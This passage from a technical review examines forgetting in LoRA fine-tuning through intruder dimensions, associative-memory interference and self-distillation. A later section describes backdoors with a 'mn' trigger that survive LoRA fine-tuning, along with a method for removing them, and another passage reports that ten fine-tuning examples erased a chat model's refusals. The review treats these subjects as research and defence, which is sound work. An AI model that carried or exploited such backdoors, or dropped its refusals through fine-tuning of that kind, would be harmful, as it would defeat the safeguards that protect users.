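In an appendix, Shuttleworth and colleagues suggested a cruder rule, that a random spike should create an intruder if it is stronger than the top singular value. In this example, the spike would need a strength above 2 instead of 1. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. Every term z/(z² − σᵢ²) is at least 1/z, so D(z₀) is at least 1/z₀² and θ̄ can never be above z₀. The two rules agree when one singular value is far larger than all the others. If all the singular values are equal, a random spike of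 any strength produces a new leading singular value.

### Tests on trained adapters

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters of rank 16 or 256, which together modify 9,840 matrices. For each matrix, they tried 25 values of s across a hundredfold range and noted the first at which an intruder appeared. Averaged over adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of this measured threshold for 82.2% of matrices, above the 70% pass mark they had set beforehand. (Averaging by adapter limits the influence of OLMoE, which accounts for 6,272 of the matrices and is the model on which the formula did best.) On six adapters trained by other people, the figure was 81%.

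The matrices in one adapter tend to have similar thresholds, so predicting them to within a factor of two is not very difficult. Assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter puts 83% of the predictions in that range. But the median is only available after the scans, and it cannot show which matrices will produce intruders first. The formula can rank the matrices, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the measured one. When one matrix had an intruder at the deployed strength and another did not, the formula correctly distinguished them 89% of the time.

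The cruder rule was within a factor of two for only 71% of matrices, but it ranked them slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72. The formula ranked matrices poorly in models such as OLMo-2, where some matrices have a few isolated singular values far above the rest. Xie and Alanwar had also planned a second version that leaves out these isolated values. The geometric mean of the two versions was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. They chose this combination after seeing their own results, but it did just as well on the six outside adapters.

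In 22 of 24 adapters, intruders appeared earlier than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Part of the reason is that the prediction assumes the update's directions are random relative to W0. They are not, because the gradients that train A and B pass through the pretrained model. Using the measured position of the leading spike closed about half the gap. Accounting for the adapter's several spikes, any of which might cross the threshold first, closed about half of what remained.

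They also built five kinds of artificial update for about 24 of Qwen's matrices, all the same total size relative to the threshold. A single random spike of this size should produce an intruder at s = 0.5.

| Directions of the artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruder in every matrix, at a median s of 0.50 |
| 16 random directions | Intruders at about three times that s |
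| One leading pretrained direction | No intruder at any strength |
| Several leading pretrained directions | No intruder at any strength |
| One lower-ranked pretrained direction | New leading singular value at about s = 0.5, but no intruder |

The formula is therefore accurate on real weight matrices when the update is random and concentrated in one direction. Spreading the same total size equally over 16 directions makes each a quarter as strong, so intruders should appear at four times the original s. They appeared at a somewhat smaller s than that, again because any of the 16 could cross the threshold first.

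### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned two of their models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training data and number of steps as for LoRA. They estimated how many directions each update was spread across using the participation ratio, which is higher when the directions share the update's squared size more evenly. It was about 385 per matrix in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside the leading pretrained directions, the strongest part of the update was typically 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. Shuttleworth and colleagues had also found an effective rank above 400 for full fine-tuning updates in RoBERTa, whose matrices are much smaller.

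Xie and Alanwar attribute the lack of intruders to this spread, and say that LoRA concentrates a comparable total size in at most r directions. Their figures suggest that the full fine-tuning updates were also smaller. Gathering an update with a participation ratio of 385 into a single direction would multiply its strength by at most √385, or about 20. In Qwen that would bring it to only a tenth of the threshold. (This is a rough estimate, because the 0.5% leaves out the leading pretrained directions.)

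A full fine-tuning update spreads over hundreds of directions, but it favours some of them more than random noise would. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared full fine-tuning updates with random matrices of the same shapes. In Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's squared size on average, against 0.6% for noise, and a long tail of weak directions held most of the rest. The participation ratio was about half that of noise. In Xie and Alanwar's models, however, even the favoured directions were much too weak to produce intruders.

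Altaf also warns that rounding can distort such measurements. His first runs stored the weights in a 16-bit format, and 77–98% of them never changed because the training updates were so small that they were rounded away.

### Strength and forgetting

Xie and Alanwar tested whether forgetting begins near the threshold by scaling whole adapters up and down and measuring perplexity on encyclopedic text. A rank-256 adapter for Llama had a median measured threshold of 1.74. Its perplexity was 7.2 at the deployed strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen had a median threshold of 3.80, and its perplexity only rose from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range.

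Across 16 adapters, perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times that of the original model at a value of s that was typically about 1.4 times the adapter's median measured threshold. The two values had a rank correlation of 0.86.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Both quantities are multiples of the adapter's deployed strength, so a strong adapter will tend to have low values of both whether or not intruders cause the damage. The researchers also looked for the rise in perplexity only between 0.5 and 3 times each adapter's threshold, so the two could not differ by much. In a second batch of adapters, the rise came at 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold.

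The Mistral comparison described earlier, with a perplexity of 9,340 against 39, is more direct. But at the strength used, 221 of the 224 matrices were past the threshold, so the milder condition put the whole change into the remaining three. The difference in perplexity may partly reflect how many matrices changed. The split in Qwen was more even, with 143 matrices past the threshold and 53 below it. Strengthening the first group raised perplexity by 4.20, and strengthening the second raised it by 2.69. Xie and Alanwar think these differences are underestimates, because matching the total size of the changes pushed some matrices in the second group past their own thresholds.

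### Capping the strength

The threshold depends only on the pretrained weights, so developers can calculate it before training. Xie and Alanwar used it to limit α in each layer so that the update's strength would be at most 0.7 times the threshold when training ended. They needed one earlier training run to estimate how strong the update would become.

On Mistral at rank 256, the cap reduced the rise in perplexity by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77. Fine-tuning without the cap lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 62.6% to 53.4%. Capped versions scored about 58% and were at least as good at mathematics.

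Lowering α equally in every layer worked about as well as setting a separate limit for each layer, and halving the learning rate reduced the rise in perplexity further, to 1.12. The adapter trained at half the rate also scored 59.0% on HellaSwag. The benefit therefore came mostly from weaker updates overall.

The formula may still be useful for deciding in advance how much to weaken the updates. It correctly identified Mistral as fragile, and the cap made almost no difference on Qwen, which was well below its thresholds. But when Xie and Alanwar raised the strength of Qwen's layers towards their thresholds, the increase in perplexity rose from 0.35 to 0.99. Either forgetting grows below the threshold, or some layers crossed it early.

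### Why two studies disagree about rank

Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruders at high ranks, while Xie and Alanwar found more. The threshold depends on the pretrained matrix and not on the rank, so the two groups' updates must have changed differently as rank increased.

Both studies set α = 2r, so γ was 2 at every rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the rank rose, by a factor of 64 between rank 1 and rank 64. Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate fixed, and the strength of the update in Mistral grew from 0.72 times the median threshold at rank 8 to 1.14 times at rank 256.

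In Mistral, the learning rate affects the share of matrices with an intruder more than the rank does. At rank 256, raising the learning rate 32-fold, from 0.000025 to 0.0008, increased the share from 0% to 100%. Raising the rank 32-fold, from 8 to 256, increased it only from 49% to 91%. A 64-fold cut in the learning rate could therefore outweigh the effect of a higher rank. Changing γ also has a large effect. At rank 64, switching to rsLoRA's scaling raised γ from 2 to 16 and the share from 66% to 96%.

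The learning rate might also explain why Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at every rank when they fixed α at 8. If they still kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, the learning rate for their rank-64 adapter was 16 times higher than with α = 2r. Because γ was 16 times smaller, the part of the update that came from training B alone would have been about the same size. But A would have moved much further from its random starting values, which could have concentrated the update in fewer directions.

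Intruders may still disappear at very high ranks for a different reason. Shuttleworth and colleagues found none in a LLaMA2-7B adapter of rank 2048, far above the highest rank that Xie and Alanwar tested. An adapter of that rank can spread its update over as many directions as full fine-tuning does.

### A transition in the representations

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, look for a transition in the model's representations instead of its weights. They study a simplified transformer with a single attention head, identical weights in every layer and no feed-forward blocks. They treat the tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers, and describe them by their overall distribution, which is what "mean-field" refers to. With enough layers, the tokens gather in clusters, and under certain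 conditions they all end up pointing along u₁, the leading eigenvector of the value matrix. Koubbi and colleagues use the movement of these clusters as a proxy for forgetting.

Suppose every layer has its own random adapter. Over L layers, the random effects partly cancel and their sum grows only in proportion to √L. Each layer moves the tokens by a step proportional to 1/L, so the total effect disappears in deep networks unless the size of the adapters grows in proportion to √L. If it does, the average squared distance of a token from u₁ settles at about

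sum over i ≥ 2 of κ / (2(λ₁ − λᵢ) + dκ)

Here κ measures the size of the adapters, λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the value matrix, and d is the width of the model. When dκ is small, a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.1 below λ₁ contributes about ten times as much as one whose eigenvalue is 1 below λ₁. The sum grows smoothly with κ. The "phase transition" that Koubbi and colleagues describe therefore separates two ways of scaling adapters with depth. Unlike θ̄, it does not give a critical strength for a particular model.

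If every layer has the same adapter, the effects do not cancel. Koubbi and colleagues prove that the tokens stay near their original clusters for some number of layers and, under further assumptions, leave them in deeper layers. A small change can thus grow as it passes through the layers. They found a similar pattern when they trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3 0.6B and looked for the first layer whose representations differed from the original model's by more than 20%. Over training, this layer moved on average from about layer 28, the last one, to about layer 16.

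One of their experiments also bears on whether crossing the intruder threshold causes forgetting. They added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to the same model and measured its loss on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. The loss rose sharply once the total size of the added matrix (its Frobenius norm) was large enough, and matrices of the same size had the same effect regardless of rank. A rank-256 random matrix has a much weaker leading direction than a rank-4 one of the same total size, so it should need a much larger total size to produce an intruder. If intruders were the main cause of the higher loss, the low-rank matrices should have raised it more than high-rank ones of the same size. For random updates, total size therefore seems to matter more than whether any one direction crosses the threshold.

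When Koubbi and colleagues trained the adapters, rank did affect forgetting, which their theory of random adapters does not explain. They suggest that training steers the update towards directions where it does more damage. In the value matrices, the trained updates overlapped with the leading pretrained input direction more than random ones would, and at ranks 8 and 32 the overlap grew during training. This is compatible with Xie and Alanwar's finding that artificial updates along leading pretrained directions never produced intruders, because an update can overlap with one such direction more than chance would predict and still lie mostly outside it. For example, in 1,024 dimensions, a random rank-8 update captures on average 0.8% of a given direction's squared length, so an update with twice that overlap would still capture only 1.6%.

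## How a new association displaces an old one

Two updates of equal strength can damage different facts. A model that has just learned that an unfamiliar town is in Greece might start to place Milan in Greece too, yet still place Osaka in Japan. The usual explanation treats a weight matrix as an associative memory, in which all the stored facts share the same weights.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

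A linear associative memory stores pairs of vectors in one matrix by adding up their products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Each key k represents an input, such as the name of a city, and each value v is the output direction for its answer. (These keys are unrelated to the key matrices in attention.) If the keys have length 1, the matrix responds to k₁ with

Wk₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + (k₃·k₁)v₃ + …

When the keys are perpendicular, the output is exactly v₁. Otherwise it also contains the other values, each in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key for v₁. A little of this mixing does no harm, because the model picks the answer with the highest score, so v₁ only has to score higher than the others.

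This tolerance greatly increases how many associations a matrix can store. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a d by d matrix can store a number of associations proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors, if the keys and answer directions are random and every key has its own answer. At most d keys can be perpendicular to each other, so storing this many requires overlapping keys. Under the same conditions, a matrix of rank m can store about md associations, which for rank 8 and width 4096 is roughly 33,000 before the logarithmic factors. They construct the low-rank memory by taking one gradient step on one factor and leaving the other at its random values, much like LoRA's first step. A low rank therefore does not prevent an adapter from storing many new facts.

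Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented evidence that language models store facts this way in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as one asking where the Space Needle is. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the output of a middle feed-forward block at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention output at the same token recovered only 1.6.

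Meng and colleagues next treated the second matrix of one such block as a linear associative memory and wrote false facts into it with rank-one updates. The false answer nearly always became more probable than the true one. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. These edits show that the matrix can hold a fact in this form, but not that pretraining stored facts there. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on a single false fact was much less precise. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it lowered the share of related-subject cases in which the true answer was more probable from 83.0% to 10.3%.

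### Key overlap and margin

Suppose the model scores each possible answer y by the dot product of its direction u_y with the memory's output, so that the score for an input with key k is u_y·Wk. One gradient step on a new fact, with key k′ and answer a′, changes the matrix by

ΔW = η(u_a′ − ū)k′ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step adds a rank-one term along the new key. For an old fact with key k, the score of answer y therefore changes by

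η u_y·(u_a′ − ū) × (k′·k)

The old fact affects this change only through the key overlap k′·k. The rest of the expression determines the size of the update and which answers it makes more likely.

An old answer survives as long as the change is smaller than its margin, which is the gap between its score and that of its closest competitor. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 2 as the answer for Milan. Training on the new town raises Greece relative to Italy by a total of 4 when the input is the new town itself. If both keys have length 1 and their overlap is 0.6, Greece gains 2.4 on Italy for Milan and the answer flips. If the overlap is 0.1, Greece gains only 0.4 and Italy still leads by 1.6. With these numbers, the answer flips at any overlap above 0.5. (The old fact's own term is still part of the sum, so an answer lost in this way can sometimes return.)

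In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues extended this calculation to many new facts. Pushes towards different answers partly cancel, and the typical disturbance to an old fact is proportional to

η√(S/d), where S = number of new facts × average squared overlap with the old key

Learning a hundred times as many new facts would cause ten times the disturbance, and doubling every overlap would have the same effect as learning four times as many. The model is more likely to lose an old fact when the disturbance is large relative to that fact's margin.

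The derivation assumes a small learning rate, keys that stay fixed and a different answer for every new fact. The last assumption fails in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, where thousands of places share a limited number of countries as answers. They therefore use the theory only to predict which of two conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much.

### What low rank changes

For an old key k, LoRA adds γBAk to the layer's output, so the output is unchanged exactly when BAk = 0. This holds whenever Ak = 0, meaning k is perpendicular to all r rows of A. If the columns of B are linearly independent, BAk is zero only when Ak = 0. Otherwise, B can also map a nonzero Ak to zero.

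All the new facts must share r read directions. As in LoRA's first training step, interference therefore depends on how much two keys overlap after A has compressed them, which can be less than the original keys overlap. Suppose the new key is (1, 0) and the old key is (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap by 0.6. A rank-one adapter that reads along a = (1, 0) disturbs the old fact as much as before. An adapter that reads along a = (0.8, −0.6) gets 0.8 from the new key and 0 from the old one. If it writes 25% more strongly to compensate, the new fact gets its full push of 4 and Milan's scores do not change.

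The condensed overlap can also be larger, so a LoRA step can disturb even inputs perpendicular to the one it learns from. Training only on new facts gives no signal for choosing a harmless read direction over a harmful one, so methods that protect old keys have to supply that information.

A rank-8 adapter on a layer of width 4096 leaves the output unchanged for inputs in a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions. But if a memory stores more associations than it has dimensions, its keys will usually span the whole space. When they do, any nonzero update changes the output for at least one old key. Whether the model loses that fact depends on the margin by which the correct answer outscored the alternatives.

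Even an old key with BAk = 0 is safe only at that layer. Earlier layers compute k, and if their adapters shift it by δ, the layer's output changes by

W0δ + γBAδ

The first term is present even if this layer has no adapter. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* when they spread thousands of edits over six feed-forward layers of GPT-J. They edited the layers in order and recomputed the keys after each one.

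In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies, then fine-tuned the whole model on new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small feed-forward network with no attention showed the same collapse. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly damaged associations in the feed-forward layers, rather than changing where attention heads look. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop in recall.

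### Learning new facts in a pretrained model

Kaplan and colleagues studied the same problem in pretrained language models, using questions about four relations, such as which country a place is in. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B each question with 20 different sets of worked examples. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly every time and as unknown if it never did. They then trained all the model's weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts held out of training.

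During the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower when training included the unknown facts than when it didn't.

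Margins seem to matter as well. Accuracy fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with only some of the sets of examples. On firmly known facts, it fell by about 13 points from its level before fine-tuning. Less certain facts presumably have smaller margins, so a smaller disturbance can flip the model's answers.

They then repeated the training with only some of the weights free to change:

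| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | n/a | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones, so this result does not show that attention layers can store new facts without harming old ones. Training only part of the feed-forward block gave intermediate results. When only the block's input matrices were trained, the model learned 24.2% of the unknown facts and scored 88.3% on the held-out facts. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, and only training a single type of attention matrix prevented it. All these experiments used full-rank updates, so they are also weak evidence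 that LoRA on attention alone would be safe.

### Overlap against other explanations

New facts might displace old ones for reasons unrelated to overlap. A model with limited capacity might have to discard some facts to make room for others. Alternatively, fine-tuning might teach the model to guess confidently, because every training example rewards it for giving an answer, even when it does not know the answer. If limited capacity is the cause, damage should grow with the number of new facts, whereas if learned guessing is the cause, damage should occur whenever the training data contain unknown facts. Neither explanation depends on how the new names are spelled.

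Kaplan and colleagues separated these explanations by varying the number of new facts and the kind of name independently. Every new fact assigned a made-up place to a country, using the same question template. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both conditions. With a million pieced-together names, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand facts to a million.

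This is strong evidence against a simple capacity limit, because a million identifiers paired with countries should also take up a lot of capacity. It also rules out a general habit of guessing. But the model might learn to guess only when a name resembles those in the training data. Real city names do so in only one of the two conditions, so this habit could produce the same pattern. To distinguish it from interference, researchers could check whether the model's wrong answer for a real city tends to be the country of the most similar invented cities.

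Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made little difference to forgetting. Training on name-like places still caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting, while training on identifiers caused about 4. Changing the key from a name-like place to an identifier therefore affected forgetting far more than changing the answer.

The researchers also created intermediate cases by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like string with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's last-layer representations of the new names were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

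| New names | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The theory predicts the ranking correctly but not the sizes of the effects. A similarity of 0.45 is substantial, and by the formula for S, a million identifiers should disturb an old fact about six times as much as 10,000 name-like places, but they caused 4 points of forgetting instead of 10.3.

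One likely reason is that the activations share a large common component, which raises the similarity between any two names. The researchers spread the new facts evenly over the countries, so pushes along this component should mostly cancel. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* supports this explanation with a small associative memory whose keys have a common component. New facts made old ones collapse suddenly when the new answers came from one half of the vocabulary, but caused only gradual forgetting when they came from all of it. Forgetting may therefore depend on the overlap that remains after removing the common component.

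The theory's assumption that keys stay fixed was not quite right either. In a middle layer, the representations of known places moved by about 5% (measured as one minus the cosine similarity) while the model learned the question format. They stayed there when the new places had identifiers, but moved by about 11% when the new places had name-like names. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from changes in the old keys as well as from new terms in the memory.

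### Similar names and similar keys

Keys can also overlap for reasons other than similar names. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to replace true facts with false ones, such as Lyon being the capital of France. They then tested four models of 2 to 31 billion parameters on other facts that the models had answered correctly before the edit. These facts were up to five links away from the edited fact in a network of shared people, places and things, and errors appeared at every distance.

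Across about 139,000 pairs of edited and tested facts, how similarly the two names were spelled had only a 0.05 correlation with whether the tested answer became wrong. When the names were nearly identical, about 64% of tested answers became wrong, compared with about 35% when they were dissimilar, but nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the pairs. To predict interference, researchers would have to compare the model's internal representations rather than the text, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

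Facts whose answers appeared in many other facts were the most vulnerable. This is surprising if models know popular facts best, since those facts should then have large margins. Perhaps their keys overlap with more of the other keys. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they found that updates involving popular entities changed attention more when the models processed related facts.

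Fine-tuning on facts about random identifiers can still damage a model's general abilities. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in real map data with identifiers. They then trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at reduced precision. At rank 8, the best checkpoints answered about 79% of reworded questions correctly and kept 97.5% of the original model's average score on five general benchmarks. At rank 64, they answered about 90% correctly but kept only 39% of that score.

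The same trade-off appeared with ordinary LoRA on a smaller model. When the rank increased from 8 to 32, accuracy on reworded questions rose from 76% to 86%, and the benchmark average fell from 57.0% to 40.2%. The benchmarks covered abilities such as coding and following instructions, so these results do not contradict Kaplan and colleagues' finding that almost no old facts were lost. Zheng and colleagues also found that the weights changed more at higher ranks, so rank may not have been the only cause of these differences.

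### LoRA and self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment on known and unknown facts with several methods that might reduce forgetting. They ran LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 on all the weight matrices. Some of the other methods penalised changes to the weights, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) put the largest penalties on weights that seemed important for known facts. Self-distillation penalised changes in the model's output.

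| Method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

LoRA still fell 10 to 12 points below the peak of 93%. It learned as many new facts as full fine-tuning, so it had to write as many new associations. Limiting the rank reduced the damage to old associations only slightly, and the higher rank did slightly better.

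For self-distillation, the researchers first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy of this model as a "teacher" and then trained the model on the full mixture of known and unknown facts. To the usual prediction loss, they added a penalty for next-token probabilities that differed from the teacher's.

The associative memory explains why penalising changes in the output works better than penalising changes in the weights. The size of the weight change from one new fact is η × |u_a′ − ū| × |k′|, which does not depend on any old key, so a penalty on that size doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. A new fact interferes with old ones by changing the scores of competing answers, and the output penalty limits those changes directly.

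Follow-up tests on 10,000 name-like places support this explanation. A weight penalty with gradients matched in size to those of self-distillation left about 10 points of forgetting, as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the output penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens reduced forgetting to about 3 points, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The penalty therefore has to cover the most probable competing answers.

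Self-distillation applies the penalty only to the training examples, yet it protected facts that were not among them, probably because the protection also spreads through key overlap. If Milan's key resembles Bergadena's, then limiting the change in Bergadena's scores also limits the change in Milan's. The method doesn't depend on which weights are trainable, so it could in principle be combined with LoRA, although the researchers compared the two only as alternatives.

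Another experiment tested self-distillation on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, in which any new facts were incidental. Accuracy on known facts went from about 82% to 85.2% with self-distillation, and to 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. The test had only 229 questions, so each was worth about 0.4 percentage points.

### When an unwanted association survives

Low key overlap also protects unwanted associations. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a trigger, such as the meaningless string "mn". Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so later fine-tuning on that data is unlikely to change how the model responds to it.

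Luong and Chen (*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, 2026) studied text classifiers whose weights contained a backdoor of this kind before fine-tuning. The table shows how often "mn" still produced the attacker's label after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. RoRA is Luong and Chen's modified version of LoRA. The figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA come from an earlier study.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
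|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| RoBERTa | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor either. On a task about grammatical sentences, the backdoor still worked more than 98% of the time in all three models.

Luong and Chen derived a condition under which an update suppresses a backdoor in a linear classifier. The update does not have to find the trigger and cancel its effect. It can instead favour the correct label so strongly that this label wins even when the trigger is present. With inputs of length 1, that is certain to happen if

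update strength > σ_pre × ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)

and ρ_cl is greater than ρ_tr. Here σ_pre is the largest singular value of the pretrained matrix, and ρ_bd measures how strongly that matrix favours the attacker's label when the trigger is present. The quantity ρ_cl measures how strongly the update favours the correct label on the clean input, and ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change this. (Luong and Chen define ρ_bd as a lower bound, but their proof needs an upper bound. Taking it as the exact value satisfies both.)

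Suppose σ_pre is 10, ρ_bd is 0.2 and ρ_cl is 0.5. If ρ_tr is 0.1, a strength above 5 is enough. If ρ_tr is 0.4, the threshold rises to 20. If ρ_tr is 0.5 or more, the condition offers no guarantee at any strength. To remove the backdoor this way, the update must therefore be both strong and aligned, meaning that it favours the correct label whether or not the trigger is present.

The trained LoRA updates had much smaller singular values than the pretrained weights. As the researchers scaled up LLaMA's adapter after training, the backdoor at first kept working almost every time, then abruptly failed. But at 128 times the original strength, accuracy on clean reviews also fell.

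RoRA is designed to improve both strength and alignment. During training, it randomly drops part of the pretrained weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. After training, it scales up the adapter in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the pretrained matrix.

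The overlap penalty was not enough by itself. When the trigger was a whole sentence, RoBERTa's backdoor still worked 93.8% of the time with the penalty alone, 65.7% with random dropping alone, and 17.1% with all three parts of the method. On the grammar task, the same kind of backdoor still worked 74.9% of the time even with the full method.

RoRA succeeded with the same low ranks as LoRA, so a backdoor can be removed at low rank, though a higher rank might still help ordinary LoRA. RoRA's final scaling step may also do harm that these experiments could not detect. It raises the adapter to about the strength at which Xie and Alanwar would expect intruder dimensions, and Luong and Chen did not test what else the model knew beyond the task they were training.

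## Associations that are hidden and associations that are erased

A model that says Milan is in Greece after fine-tuning may still store the link between Milan and Italy. This old association is hidden if the model can express it again without relearning it, and erased if fine-tuning has altered its stored content, so that removing a change common to many facts does not bring it back. The model gives the same wrong answer in both cases, so researchers have to try to recover the old association to find out which has happened.

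### How to tell them apart

The mildest way to test whether an old association is hidden or erased is to change the prompt. Researchers can also retrain the model on some old examples and test it on others, remove part of the fine-tuning update, or continue training on the new data alone and see whether recall returns. If the old answers come back with any of these methods, the model must still have stored them. If they don't, the associations may be erased, but a different prompt or edit might have recovered them.

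Removing an entire LoRA update always restores the pretrained model and discards everything new, so it is not an informative test. A more useful test for a deployed LoRA model is to remove only part of the update and see whether an old fact returns while much of the new learning remains.

### Earlier evidence

Palit and colleagues note in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that psychologists already distinguished stored memories from accessible ones in the 1960s. For language models, they cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who found that a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost.

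Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To test whether the model still stored the original facts, they retrained copies of it for one epoch on data about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Copies made just after the drop scored nearly 100%, and those made at the end of fine-tuning scored 96%. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

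They also trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the old behaviour had survived, because the refusal examples demonstrated the behaviour that the test measured.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a task, but they had little success isolating the change responsible. They tried subtracting a scaled copy of the weight change that occurred during the early epochs of training on the new people. This could raise accuracy on the original people only from 11% to 23% while keeping accuracy on the new people above 99%. Freezing the lowest layers during fine-tuning raised accuracy on the original people to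 44%.

### A shift shared by all the old facts

Palit and colleagues give a more precise account, based on a small associative memory in which the key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The unit vector μ is the same for every fact, while eᵢ is random and specific to one fact. Two different keys therefore overlap by about α. In a language model, the shared part might come from phrasing common to many facts, such as "The hometown of … is".

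The memory multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, rescales h to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to get a score for each possible answer. Transformers also use this kind of rescaling, called normalisation. The old facts form two sets, A and B, whose answers come from different halves of the vocabulary. After the memory has learned both sets, fine-tuning uses only new facts, whose answers all come from B's half.

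Let δ_b be the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state. Training on n new facts changes W₁ at the rate −(1/n) Σ δ_b k_bᵀ, so the hidden state of an old fact with key k_a moves at the rate

−(1/n) Σ (k_b·k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b. Every old state moves in the same direction because every key overlap is about α. The average is not zero because the model at first spreads its predictions for unfamiliar keys over the whole vocabulary, while the new answers all lie in one half. Every new fact therefore calls for higher scores in that half. (This is a constant push like those found in narrowly fine-tuned models.)

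Suppose the correct answer to a question from A scores 5, the next-best answer in its half scores 2, and the best answer in the other half scores 3. A shift that adds 4 to every answer in the other half hides the fact, because the best answer there now scores 7 and the model chooses it. The correct answer still leads its own half by 3, and subtracting the shift makes it rank first overall again. In the simulations, recall of A fell to 17%, but the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 93% of the facts.

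### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Recall of A collapses before the model has learned the new facts, partly recovers as the model learns them, and then slowly declines.

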